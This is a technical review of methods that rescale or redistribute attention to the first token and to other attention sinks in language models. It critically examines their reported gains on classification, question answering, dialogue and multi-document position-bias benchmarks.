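Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, it multiplies the weight of every token outside the highlighted part by 0.01 and renormalises. This preserves the ratios among highlighted tokens and among the rest, but raises each highlighted token's weight a hundredfold relative to any token outside the highlighted part. Zhang and colleagues decided against adding a constant to the highlighted tokens'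 attention scores, because a large constant would make those scores nearly equal. Adding a constant to the logits avoids this problem because it multiplies the weights by the same factor. InstABoost, a method from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same constant to the logits of all instruction tokens in every head. If it added ln γ to the first token's logit alone, it would be the rescaling formula.

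ACT, the method in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reduces attention to sinks later in the prompt and does not adjust the first token. It defines these sinks as tokens with more than five times the average attention, and they are often full stops and line breaks. In heads chosen by a trial on sample questions, ACT multiplies these sinks' weights by a factor below 1 and distributes the freed attention among the non-sink tokens in proportion to their existing weights. This preserves the ratios among the non-sink tokens but changes their ratios to the later sinks.

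Su and colleagues give a general form for redistribution, in which a method shrinks the sinks' weights and adds the freed attention in equal shares to a chosen set of targets. Adding equal shares changes the ratios even among the targets' weights. They also describe methods that shrink the sinks' weights without redistributing anything. If the sink is a first token with a zero value vector, shrinking its weight without redistribution doesn't change the head's output, so the effect of rescaling in such a head comes from the renormalising.

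Applied to the weights in the first example, the methods give:

| Edit | First token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Rescaling, γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| PASTA, token 2 highlighted | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.865 | 0.006 |
| ACT, token 1 treated as a later sink, factor 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| First token halved, freed weight shared equally | 0.400 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
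| First token halved, nothing redistributed | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Sharing the freed weight equally flattens attention among the content tokens, from 50:30:20 to about 39:32:29, even though the first token's weight has gone down. PASTA makes token 2 dominant, but it also cuts the first token's weight from 0.80 to 0.115. If the model then answers better, the improvement may come from the highlighted text or from the head passing on more of the prompt. ACT avoids this ambiguity as far as the first token is concerned, because it holds that token's weight fixed while changing the proportions among the content tokens. Rescaling changes the first token's weight and keeps those proportions fixed.

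## Rescaling experiments on classification, question answering and dialogue

Rescaling can increase or decrease a head's output. To test whether this improves a model's answers, Han and colleagues applied ZeroTuning to four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Qwen-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-14B). Seven of the 15 datasets test classification, such as whether a film review is positive (SST-2 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (SUBJ), or whether the answer to a question about a passage is true or false (BoolQ). Another seven are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and a test of logical reasoning called LogiQA. The last, MT-Bench, consists of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. In the main tests, the prompts contained no solved examples and the models generated the most probable token at each step.

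### Fitting the edit to a task

ZeroTuning does not change the model's parameters, but it requires choosing which heads to edit and by how much. Han and colleagues made these choices with 500 labelled examples. They raised the first token's weight in one head at a time and measured accuracy, calling a head "up-effective" if accuracy rose and "down-effective" otherwise. They then edited only heads of the more common type, by default the top 40%, and searched for the best scaling factor γ. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search took four to five minutes on one GPU.

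Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so editing any one of them probably has a tiny effect. When Yu and colleagues reduced attention to later sinks in one head at a time in Llama2-7B-chat, they reported that MMLU accuracy fell by up to 0.39 points. That is about two questions in 500, so chance could easily put a head in the wrong group. Such mistakes would make the method work less well on new questions, so they cannot explain large gains there.

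### The gains

Han and colleagues report that ZeroTuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's average classification accuracy from 59.59% to 71.44%, a gain of 11.71 points. The first figure is slightly off, since the seven unedited scores average 59.73%, which matches the reported gain. The researchers compared ZeroTuning with ACT, which reduces attention to later sinks, and with Auto-PASTA, a version of PASTA in which a language model picks the tokens to highlight.

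| Accuracy, % | Unedited | ACT | Auto-PASTA | ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 73.20 | 85.00 | 89.60 | 91.60 |
| MR (sentiment) | 89.20 | 90.80 | 91.40 | 92.00 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 45.40 | 43.80 | 47.20 | 52.00 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 69.60 | 58.60 | 72.60 | 82.40 |
| CB (does a statement follow?) | 82.14 | 82.14 | 83.93 | 89.29 |
| TREC (type of question) | 14.00 | 15.80 | 16.00 | 26.20 |
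| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 44.60 | 44.60 | 45.40 | 66.60 |

SST-2, BoolQ, TREC and SUBJ account for 80% of the total gain. The multiple-choice average rose much less, from 58.84% to 61.48%. MMLU rose from 67.4% to 68.8%. Most scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test questions per dataset. If so, the MMLU gain is a net seven questions.

The MT-Bench score rose from 7.804 to 7.966, almost entirely because the second-turn score rose from 7.353 to 7.638. Llama-2-13B-Chat improved from 6.650 to 6.916, again mostly in the second turn. In the other two models, the classification average rose from 55.10% to 68.19% (Qwen-2-7B) and from 67.67% to 71.87% (DeepSeek-R1-14B). Their multiple-choice averages rose by about two points.

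### Which tokens, layers and heads respond

To test whether the first token is special, Han and colleagues applied the same range of γ to the second, third, middle and last tokens, in all heads at once. On SST-2, BoolQ and LogiQA, rescaling the first token gave the largest and steadiest gains, which shows that it is an effective place to intervene. But the same γ is a much bigger change for a token with 80% of the attention than for one with 1%, so the first token's advantage may come entirely from its large weight. Testing for another cause would require matching the edits by how much attention they move.

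Whether the first token should get more or less attention depends on the task. SST-2 accuracy rose with γ above 1, which gives the first token more attention, whereas BoolQ and LogiQA did better with γ below 1. When Han and colleagues set γ to 1.5 in single heads, accuracy rose for some heads (up-effective) and fell for others (down-effective). More heads were up-effective on SST-2, and more were down-effective on MMLU. Editing one group worked better than editing every head.

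Editing both groups of heads, each in the direction that worked best for it, was no better than editing one. If the effects of single heads added up, the combination should have worked better. Han and colleagues suggest that the joint settings may have been poorly chosen. The heads may also interact.

They also edited the layers in three groups. Accuracy followed a similar trend in each, and editing all the layers together often worked best, but editing layers 1–10 or 11–21 usually had more effect than editing layers 22–31. They connect this difference with earlier findings that shallow and middle layers build up representations and knowledge, which deep layers then use for the task. A simpler explanation is that a change in layer 5 alters the input to every later layer, while a change in layer 30 has almost no later layers to affect. Some difference between shallow and deep layers would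 therefore be likely even if all layers did the same kind of work.

### One γ for every head

Han and colleagues also measured how much of the gain remains with less fitting. They applied γ in every head, first with a fixed value and then with a value found by search.

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in % | SST-2 | BoolQ | SUBJ | Classification average | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
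| Unedited | 73.20 | 69.60 | 44.60 | 59.73 | 58.84 |
| γ = 2, all heads | 86.20 | 70.06 | 44.80 | 62.24 | 58.58 |
| γ = 0.6, all heads | 53.80 | 72.00 | 44.60 | 56.76 | 58.02 |
| Searched γ, all heads | 89.60 | 71.20 | 45.20 | 64.59 | 60.49 |
| Searched γ, selected heads | 91.60 | 82.40 | 66.60 | 71.44 | 61.48 |

The SST-2 column is the clearest evidence that the first token's attention weight affects predictions. The two fixed settings involved no head selection, and moving γ from 0.6 to 2 changed accuracy by more than 32 points. These settings also show that no single γ is good in general, since both lowered the multiple-choice average and the scores on MMLU, PIQA (a test of everyday physics) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

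By contrast, using the same γ in every head never improved BoolQ by more than 2.4 points and barely changed SUBJ. Selecting heads added another 11.2 points on BoolQ and 21.4 on SUBJ, which together make up two-thirds of head selection's contribution to the classification average. Most of the BoolQ gain therefore comes from using labelled examples to find a set of heads whose adjustment helps on that task, rather than from a general reduction in attention to the first token.

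### Wrong answers and unusable answers

Some of the errors that ZeroTuning corrects are failures to give a permitted answer. On SST-2, where only "positive" and "negative" count, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered "neutral". Han and colleagues found that such answers became rarer at higher γ, while a γ below 1 could lead to outputs such as "neutral" or "The". Some of the fall in accuracy to 53.8% at γ = 0.6 may therefore come from unusable answers, but Han and colleagues do not report what share of the errors these made up.

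The sentiment scores suggest that it was large. MR, like SST-2, consists of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, and the unedited model scored 89.2% on it. The MR prompt mentions a movie's review, whereas the SST-2 prompt refers to "the user's message". ZeroTuning raised the SST-2 score to 91.6%, close to its 92.0% on MR. The model could evidently already classify such sentences, but the SST-2 setup kept it from doing so reliably. The unedited SST-2 score is also unstable. In a separate test of prompt wording, the unedited model scored 64.4% with the full prompt, nine points below its main result, while the edited model scored only 2.4 points below its own.

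The SUBJ results support the same conclusion. Choosing between "subjective" and "objective" at random would score about 50%, but the unedited Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.6% and Qwen-2-7B only 13.0%. A score as low as Qwen's means that the model mostly gave unusable answers or mostly swapped the labels. Either would be a problem with the answer format or the meaning of the labels more than with reading the sentence.

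Solved examples in the prompt are another way to show a model the expected format, and on BoolQ they did nearly all the work:

| Gain in points from ZeroTuning (unedited score in %) | BoolQ | SST-5 | MMLU | AQUA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.8 (69.6) | 6.6 (45.4) | 1.4 (67.4) | 4.7 (25.7) |
| One example | 2.0 (80.4) | 1.8 (47.6) | 1.6 (61.8) | 1.9 (28.1) |
| Two examples | 1.6 (83.4) | 2.0 (50.4) | 1.6 (64.4) | 7.1 (25.7) |

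The unedited model did better on BoolQ with two examples than ZeroTuning did without any. Fine-tuning the model on the same 500 labelled examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised its BoolQ score to 81.2%, compared with 82.4% for ZeroTuning and 83.6% for both together. Since such different methods all scored between 80% and 84%, the starting score of 69.6% probably understated what the model could do.

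This evidence has limits. Han and colleagues kept the heads and γ they had chosen for prompts without examples, so part of the shrinkage could come from settings that no longer suited the prompt. Examples also convey more than format, so format may not explain all of the shrinkage. On MMLU, the gain stayed at about 1.5 points regardless of the number of examples, so this small gain may have nothing to do with format.

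The SST-2 result is not specific to the first token either. ACT gained 11.8 points without adjusting that token's weight, and Auto-PASTA gained 16.4, compared with 18.4 for ZeroTuning. In the heads it edits, Auto-PASTA directly shifts attention from the first token to highlighted words, while ZeroTuning with γ above 1 increases attention to the first token. If opposite changes to the first token's weight correct a similar number of answers, too little attention to that token is unlikely to have caused the errors.

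### Errors the model is sure of

Han and colleagues next sorted the unedited model's SST-2 errors by the probability it had given to its answer. ZeroTuning corrected more than 80% of the errors when that probability was below 0.5, but the correction rate fell to nearly zero as the probability rose. They conclude that the method helps the model use knowledge it already has but cannot overwrite firmly learned mistakes.

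The pattern is real, but it also supports the more modest conclusion that low-confidence errors would be the first to change under almost any edit that helps overall. A small push in any direction flips close decisions more easily than lopsided ones. The "Raining?" example was a close decision, with "no" leading "yes" by 0.6 of a point. Han and colleagues also found an exception among the confident errors. When the model was sure of an answer that was not permitted, such as "neutral", a higher γ could still bring it to the right label. When it was sure of the wrong permitted label, changing γ only made it surer. This is consistent with the idea that much of the SST-2 gain comes from getting the model to use the permitted labels.

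### Choosing γ without labels

A variant of ZeroTuning sets γ without labelled data by choosing the value that minimises the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model is confident. As γ increases, the average entropy falls and then rises, and Han and colleagues found that accuracy is high where entropy is lowest. Across SST-2, SST-5, BoolQ, MMLU and LogiQA, the unedited model's average accuracy was 59.00%, compared with 67.52% when γ was tuned with labels and 67.02% when it was tuned by entropy.

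A model can be confidently wrong, so it is surprising that this works. It often fails on single questions because entropy can be lowest at a γ where the model is confident in an unusable answer or the wrong label. Han and colleagues found that averaging over a dataset removes most of this problem. Below γ = 1, the model grows more confident in unusable answers on some questions but loses confidence on others, and these changes offset each other. Above 1, accuracy tends to rise with γ, both on questions the model was confident about and on those it was unsure about.

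They chose γ by minimising the entropy on the unlabelled test questions. This used no answers, but it fitted γ to the same questions that were then used for scoring. The result applies most directly to someone who has a batch of similar questions before answering any of them. Testing the chosen γ on new questions would show how well it generalises.

### Changing a prediction and explaining it

All these edits are interventions, so they show that the first token's attention weight causally affects the model's answers. Han and colleagues go further and explain the errors, which they think occur because the model focuses too much on isolated negative words in SST-2 and too diffusely in BoolQ.

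Their examples fit this account unevenly. One BoolQ passage is about the eighth season of the television series *Hawaii Five-0*, and the question is whether the series will have a season 8. The unedited model answered "False" and explained that the eighth season had already concluded, so it cited the relevant fact but misapplied it. At γ = 0.3 it answered "True". In another example, about whether rain can fall without clouds, the edit changed the first word of the answer to the correct "True", which the model supported with a reason from the passage, but the model then wrote "False" and gave a reason for that too.

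The SST-2 examples seem to support the account better. For a review beginning "hardly a masterpiece", the unedited model outputs "negative" and cites that phrase, while at γ = 4 it outputs "positive" and cites "good" and "interesting". But the model wrote these explanations after giving the label, so they may justify the label without describing what produced it.

Where the first token's value vector is close to zero, rescaling attention to it mainly strengthens or weakens the selected heads, by an amount that varies from position to position. A further experiment could multiply the same heads' outputs by a constant and leave attention unchanged. If accuracy rose just as much, the gains would show which heads to strengthen or weaken on a given task, and rescaling attention to the first token would only be a convenient way to do so. If accuracy rose much less, the variation across positions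 would matter in its own right.

### A rerun with step-by-step reasoning

Zhu and colleagues later ran ZeroTuning as a baseline for their own method, which changes what the first token carries. They told the models to think step by step and give the final answer in a fixed format, then compared accuracy with and without rescaling. Each average below covers four benchmarks, over three runs with random sampling.

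| Average score, % | Step-by-step prompt | With rescaling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.20 | 56.80 | +0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.03 | 69.34 | +1.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images and text | 72.69 | 71.49 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images and text | 66.96 | 65.56 | −1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images and text | 72.62 | 73.98 | +1.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images and text | 77.26 | 74.82 | −2.44 |

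Three averages rose and three fell. Their standard deviations are about 1.1 to 2.0 points, so only the fall in Qwen3-VL-8B is clearly larger than this variation. On LogiQA, one of two text benchmarks that both groups used, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8 points with rescaling but gained 3.4 in the original study.

The rerun, however, tested a weaker version of the method. Zhu and colleagues applied one factor to every head and layer, and they tried only 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. They did not try γ = 2, which produced most of the SST-2 gain in the original study when applied to every head, and they included no sentiment task. In the main text, they write that they chose the factor for each model and benchmark on 10% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 90%. In an appendix, they write that they report the best value for each pair, which could mean that they chose it by test score. That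 is unlikely, because a factor of 1.0 leaves the model unedited, so choosing by test score should hardly ever give a result far below the unedited model's. Yet on M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 65.92% to 59.15%.

That fall is puzzling even for a factor chosen on separate questions. SinkTrack, another baseline in the same comparison, injects information about the input into the first token and leaves attention weights alone, yet it scored 59.53% there. On MathQA, a test of mathematical word problems, Gemma-3-12B scored 76.35% with rescaling and 76.15% with SinkTrack, against 70.05% with the step-by-step prompt alone. Two such different edits would not normally score so close to each other and so far from the unedited model. Something common to how the researchers ran both edits may explain part of the difference, in which case the gains and losses in the table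 would not cleanly measure the effect of rescaling.

The rerun suggests that uniform rescaling adds little once a prompt asks for reasoning and specifies the answer format. On MathQA, step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 31.76% to 61.24%, and rescaling then added 1.3 points. This agrees with the shrinking gains on BoolQ, where a solved example in the prompt had already corrected most of the errors that ZeroTuning could fix.

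### Moving attention by other routes

ACT came a year before ZeroTuning and calibrates attention without adjusting the first token. Yu and colleagues found that reducing attention to later sinks in a single head improved Llama2-7B-chat's MMLU accuracy in more than 76.8% of cases. On seven multiple-choice datasets, editing selected heads raised Llama-30B's average accuracy from 61.89% to 69.19%, their largest gain. Llama2-7B-chat gained 1.72 points without examples in the prompt and between 0.5 and 1.5 points with them. On MT-Bench, the largest improvement among the Llama 2 models was 0.13, compared with 0.27 for ZeroTuning on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

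ACT's gains do not transfer well to every task. In a comparison by Han and colleagues, ACT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's BoolQ accuracy from 69.6% to 58.6%. They used a fixed edit strength for ACT but searched for the γ in ZeroTuning, their own method, which gives ZeroTuning some advantage.

ARACH, the method in *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), diverts attention from the first token in GPT-2 small by adding a "hub" token alongside each text token. Each hub token can attend to the text up to its own position, and the text token beside it can attend to the hub. All the hub tokens start from the same randomly drawn vector, and the model's parameters are unchanged. An offset b, added to the hub tokens' attention logits, controls how much attention they receive. Setting b = −0.5 multiplies a hub token's attention weight by about 0.61 before renormalisation.

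| | No hub | Hub, b = 0 | Hub, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word), accuracy in % | 46.89 | 48.46 | 50.42 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), F1 score | 59.71 | 59.66 | 60.18 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 29.37 | 29.21 | 29.29 |
| PG-19 (books), perplexity | 37.33 | 37.21 | 33.11 |

On the book texts, Wang and colleagues found that the first token's share of attention fell in every layer, and that the hub tokens received roughly the share the first token had held. They suggest that the hub helps because otherwise wasted attention gives the model access to a summary of the text.

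The large improvement on PG-19 is hard to attribute to the first token's loss of attention, because the hub also gives the model a new path for information, and either change could have helped. The results with the offset b make the loss of attention a less likely explanation. A negative b takes attention away from the hub and, with the other logits unchanged, returns some of it to the first token. If the benefit came from diverting attention to the hub, weakening the hub should have reduced it. But nearly all of the PG-19 gain appeared only when Wang and colleagues weakened the hub, and perplexity kept falling as they moved b from −0.3 to −0.5.

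Wang and colleagues gave every hub token position 0 and numbered the text from 1. In GPT-2, the code for position 0 helps distinguish the first token from the others. The hub tokens may have attracted attention partly because they, rather than the first text token, had this code. If so, ARACH moved the attention sink to tokens that carry information about the text.

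## Rescaling experiments on long and multi-document prompts

Most prompts in the experiments so far were short. Many applications give a model a question and a set of retrieved documents, only a few of which help answer it. Whether the model answers correctly depends partly on where the useful document appears in the prompt, and Qiang and colleagues attribute some of this dependence to the first token.

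### Twenty documents, one answer

The usual test places one document containing the answer among distractors and varies its position in the prompt. Accuracy tends to be highest when the document comes first or last and lowest in between, a pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle". Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the same pattern in attention. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, real search questions with 20 documents each, and measured how much attention the last position gave each document, averaged over the document's tokens and all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled them, so the pattern did not come from their content.

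They then examined questions that the model got wrong when the answer was in the tenth document. Its responses tended to resemble whichever document came first. In 74% of 712 cases, the document closest in wording to the response was in the half of the documents that received more attention. Hsieh and colleagues caution that attention weights correlate with what a model writes but do not necessarily cause it. A document's first position could separately increase the attention it receives and its influence on the answer.

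To intervene on attention, they assumed that the attention a document receives is the sum of its relevance, a bias that depends only on position, and noise. They measured the bias by placing the same dummy document at each position, then subtracted it. When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, the document containing it ranked in the top three 21% of the time by raw attention and 68% of the time by corrected attention. The model's attention evidently reflected relevance, but the position bias hid much of this effect.

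Finally, Hsieh and colleagues redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected scores. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle, and the edited model did better in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is causal evidence that the division of attention among documents affects answers. The experiment doesn't test the first token's influence, because the edit kept the documents' total attention constant and so left the first token's weight unchanged. They leave the root cause of the bias open, but name the pretraining text, the architecture and the optimisation process as candidates.

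### The first token and the first document

The left arm of the U-shaped attention curve is attention to the first document. The first token comes before that document and is usually a BOS marker that isn't part of any document. Within one head, rescaling the first token's attention weight at the last position doesn't change the ratios between the documents' weights, so it can't flatten the curve.

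Changing those ratios through the first token requires an edit at other positions, so that the documents' states change before the last position attends to them. Qiang and colleagues edit the attention weights from the document tokens to the first token.

### Initial saliency

Qiang and colleagues accept the common view that the right arm of the U arises because position codes lead models to favour nearby tokens. For the left arm, they propose a property called initial saliency, by which tokens that attend strongly to the first token receive more attention when the model predicts the next token. Tokens near the start have few others to attend to, so they give the first token a larger share of their attention. Initial saliency would then lead the model to give the early documents extra attention.

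They support the claim about early tokens with an inequality. If every token receives a weight of at least ε, the token at position i can give the first token at most

$$\alpha_{i0} \le 1 - i\varepsilon$$

The paper states a lower bound of this kind, but the premise implies only an upper bound. A falling upper bound does not show that the attention weight on the first token falls. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is still 0.8 at position 2,000. A fall is still plausible, since Gu and colleagues found lower sink rates in longer texts, but its size has to be measured.

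The researchers also tested initial saliency by intervention, using 200 questions with ten documents each and three models of 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Vicuna and Tulu 2). They lowered the weight that tokens in the first two documents gave to the first token, raised it for tokens in the fifth and sixth documents, or did both. They then counted how many of the 30% most-attended tokens were in each document. Lowering the weight reduced the count in the first two documents, and raising it increased the count in the fifth and sixth. Doing both produced the clearest change. So the attention that a document's tokens pay to the first token affects how much attention they later receive.

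### An edit that works through the value vector

The resulting method first finds the documents that contain disproportionately many highly attended tokens. At each token i, it then multiplies the attention weight on the first token by a factor γ_i, chosen to reduce attention to those documents and increase attention to the rest of the prompt. Qiang and colleagues got the best results when they applied the method only to the middle layers.

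Unlike ZeroTuning, this method does not renormalise, so the weights at an edited position no longer sum to 1. Only one term of the head output changes:

$$o_i' - o_i = (\gamma_i - 1)\,\alpha_{i0}\,v_0$$

The edit adds or removes a multiple of the first token's value vector, v_0, and leaves the content part of the output unchanged. By this equation, the head's output would not change if v_0 were zero, so everything the method achieves must begin with v_0. Qiang and colleagues, however, suggest that skipping renormalisation is harmless because the first token carries no meaning. The method may work because a document token that takes in more of v_0 comes to resemble the first token, so that its keys in later layers attract more attention. Qiang and colleagues similarly suggest that tokens with vectors like the start marker's also draw attention.

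Adding renormalisation to the method lowered Llama 2's score on the multi-document test from 34.3% to 25.4%. Moving the excess attention to key tokens instead gave 31.1%. Renormalisation also changes how much each position takes in from the content tokens, which is the main effect of ZeroTuning in heads where v_0 is short. The method and ZeroTuning both scale the first token's attention weight, but they alter different parts of the head output, so the success of one is weak evidence that the other works.

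### Where the gains fall

The main tests used the same three models and Qwen1.5-7B. On 2,655 questions with 20 documents each, average accuracy rose by 3.6 points in Llama 2, 0.9 in Tulu 2, 0.8 in Vicuna and 0.5 in Qwen1.5. On a retrieval task with 50 key-value pairs, in prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points.

If the method worked by flattening the U, accuracy should rise mainly in the middle. Averaging the published multi-document scores by position gives a way to check:

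| Accuracy in %, unedited → edited | Answer in document 1 or 20 | Answer in document 5, 10 or 15 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 39.4 → 42.9 | 30.8 → 34.6 | 8.6 → 8.3 |
| Vicuna | 56.8 → 56.3 | 46.5 → 48.2 | 10.3 → 8.1 |
| Tulu 2 | 46.0 → 46.0 | 31.0 → 32.4 | 15.0 → 13.6 |
| Qwen1.5 | 66.0 → 65.6 | 56.4 → 57.4 | 9.6 → 8.2 |

Llama 2's accuracy rose the most, but it rose almost equally at every position, so its U-shaped accuracy curve moved up without flattening much. The improvement was therefore mostly not a correction of position bias. In the other three models, the accuracy gap between positions narrowed by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but most of it remained.

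The key-value results fit the theory better. The edit lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 79.6% to 71.6% when the target was the first pair, but raised it from 20.0% to 25.6% when the target was the thirtieth pair and from 23.8% to 35.0% when it was the last. On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, the edit raised the average score only slightly, from 32.6 to 32.9 in Llama 2 and from 38.3 to 38.5 in Qwen1.5.

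Qiang and colleagues also combined their edit with two methods that change how a model handles position. Adding the edit improved 14 of the 15 averages they report, by up to 3.4 points. The position methods alone often had far larger effects. SelfExtend, which groups the positions of distant tokens, raised Llama 2's key-value retrieval accuracy from 42.3% to 80.1% but lowered Qwen1.5's from 99.1% to 62.7%. In these two models at least, how the model encodes position affects retrieval much more than the first-token edit does.

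Another test replaced the start marker at position 0 with a line break, a colon or a full stop. With the edit, Llama 2 scored 33.5%, 34.1% and 32.5% respectively on the first 500 questions, compared with 34.3% when the marker was kept. Qiang and colleagues conclude that the edit helps whichever token comes first. The comparison does not establish a gain for any of the four tokens, because the paper gives no unedited scores for these prompts and unedited Llama 2 also averaged 34.3% on the full set of questions.

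### Does the first token cause the U-shape?

The experiment with ten documents shows that changing attention to the first token can move attention from one document to another, but it does not show whether the first token produces the U in an unmodified model. That depends on how much early and middle documents naturally differ in their attention to the first token, and on how much of the U would disappear without that difference.

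The method can't answer this, because it selects documents by how much attention they already receive and so counteracts an imbalance whatever its cause. Even if position codes or the opening words of the prompt entirely caused the left arm, using v_0 to make the early documents attract less attention could still reduce it. A direct test would give the first token the same weight at every document token and check whether the left arm disappears.

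The paper also lacks a control for the first token itself. The edit amounts to adding multiples of v_0 to the document tokens, so the natural comparison is to add a different vector of the same length at the same positions, or to scale the weights on a different token. If these worked equally well, the first token would be just a convenient way to mark documents for more or less attention. The paper does not report its scaling factors either, which makes the result hard to reproduce exactly.

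Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute to the U and that their account of initial saliency is incomplete. They add that the U may be useful, since important information in real texts often comes at the beginning or the end. Their results show that attention to the first token can shift attention between documents, but they show only a small effect on position bias in accuracy and do not establish how much of the U the first token causes.

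### Three hundred tokens of padding

Han and colleagues tested ZeroTuning on longer prompts by inserting up to 300 irrelevant tokens between the first token and the task. They kept the heads and scaling factors they had chosen for the original prompts.

| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, % | No padding | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, unmodified | 73.2 | 68.4 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
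| SST-2, rescaled | 91.6 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| BoolQ, unmodified | 69.6 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| BoolQ, rescaled | 82.4 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| LogiQA, unmodified | 39.4 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| LogiQA, rescaled | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| PIQA, unmodified | 83.6 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| PIQA, rescaled | 85.4 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.8 |

On SST-2 with 300 added tokens, the unmodified model scores 32.0% and the rescaled one 85.4%. Han and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that rescaling stabilises the flow of information when the relevant text is further from the first token. If so, the benefit should also grow with padding on the other tasks. It rose on LogiQA from 3.0 to 5.2 points, with a peak of 6.4 at 100 tokens, but stayed between 12.6 and 13.8 points on BoolQ and between 1.6 and 2.2 on PIQA.

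A score of 32% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing between "positive" and "negative", so the model must often have given some other answer or mixed up the labels. Even without padding, it tended to answer "neutral", and irrelevant text before the instructions may have strengthened that tendency. The proportion of unusable answers at each length would show whether it did.

Three hundred tokens is short compared with the key-value prompts above, which are almost seven times as long, and some of the tests below, which use about 30,000 tokens. The padding also always comes before the task, so the experiment doesn't measure how accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information. It shows that ZeroTuning's settings still work after a modest change to the prompt, but provides little evidence about long or multi-document prompts.

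### Changing attention to the documents

Other methods edit attention to the documents instead of the first token. *DSAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each paragraph's relevance from the attention logits that the question and the last position give it. It then multiplies those logits by a factor between 0.7 and 1, with higher factors for relevant paragraphs and an extra increase for relevant ones in the middle. It also shrinks the logits between relevant and irrelevant paragraphs. DSAS does all of this in the second half of the layers and requires no training.

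Across seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 41.1 to 45.5. Removing the allowance for middle paragraphs lowered this to 44.4, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on correcting for position. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 47.5 to 51.7 with the full method and kept nearly all of that gain without the allowance, scoring 51.6. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the exception, scoring 30.4 without the allowance compared with 31.3 unedited.

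For most of these models, then, better separation of relevant from irrelevant paragraphs mattered more than position. Li and colleagues found that even when a model answered wrongly, it attended more to the paragraphs with the evidence than to the others, but the difference was too small. When they went from 10 to 40 paragraphs, unedited Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.4 points and the edited model lost 1.2.

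DSAS does not edit the first token directly, but it can still change how much attention that token receives. Multiplying a positive logit by a number below 1 lowers it, so where the logits are positive, DSAS reduces attention to nearly every paragraph, and some of that attention shifts to the first token. Where the logits are negative, the effect reverses, as it did when ZeroTuning scaled the first token's key. The gains show that differences between paragraphs can matter without such an edit, but they do not show that the first token's attention weight stayed constant.

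Attention Sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced in 2023, moves the documents themselves. It measures how much attention each document receives as the model starts its answer, puts the most-attended documents at the end, and repeats the process. In *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one sort would be enough after correcting for position. They estimated the usual attention at each position from the low-attention documents in the same prompt, then subtracted this estimate from each document's attention or divided by it. Each prompt held about 28,000 tokens and 166 documents. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

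| Accuracy, % | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, a single uncorrected sort already moved the answer to position 165 of 166 on average, so there was almost nothing left to correct. In the second model, which strongly favours documents near the end, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five, even though Tang and colleagues had tuned it on the test questions.

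This result complicates the additive model of Hsieh and colleagues. Qiang and colleagues use the same model when they divide position bias into a part from position codes and a part from initial saliency. If position only added a fixed amount to each document's attention, subtracting that amount once should reveal the relevant document. Repeated sorting may work better because moving a document closer to the end changes how strongly the model responds to its content, which makes the next measurement more informative. A poor estimate of the bias would also explain why a single subtraction falls short, and Tang and colleagues did not measure which explanation is correct.

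### A U-shape before training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) proposes a theory of position bias that does not require an attention sink. Before training, queries and keys are random, so each position spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Stacking many such layers produces the U-shaped position bias.

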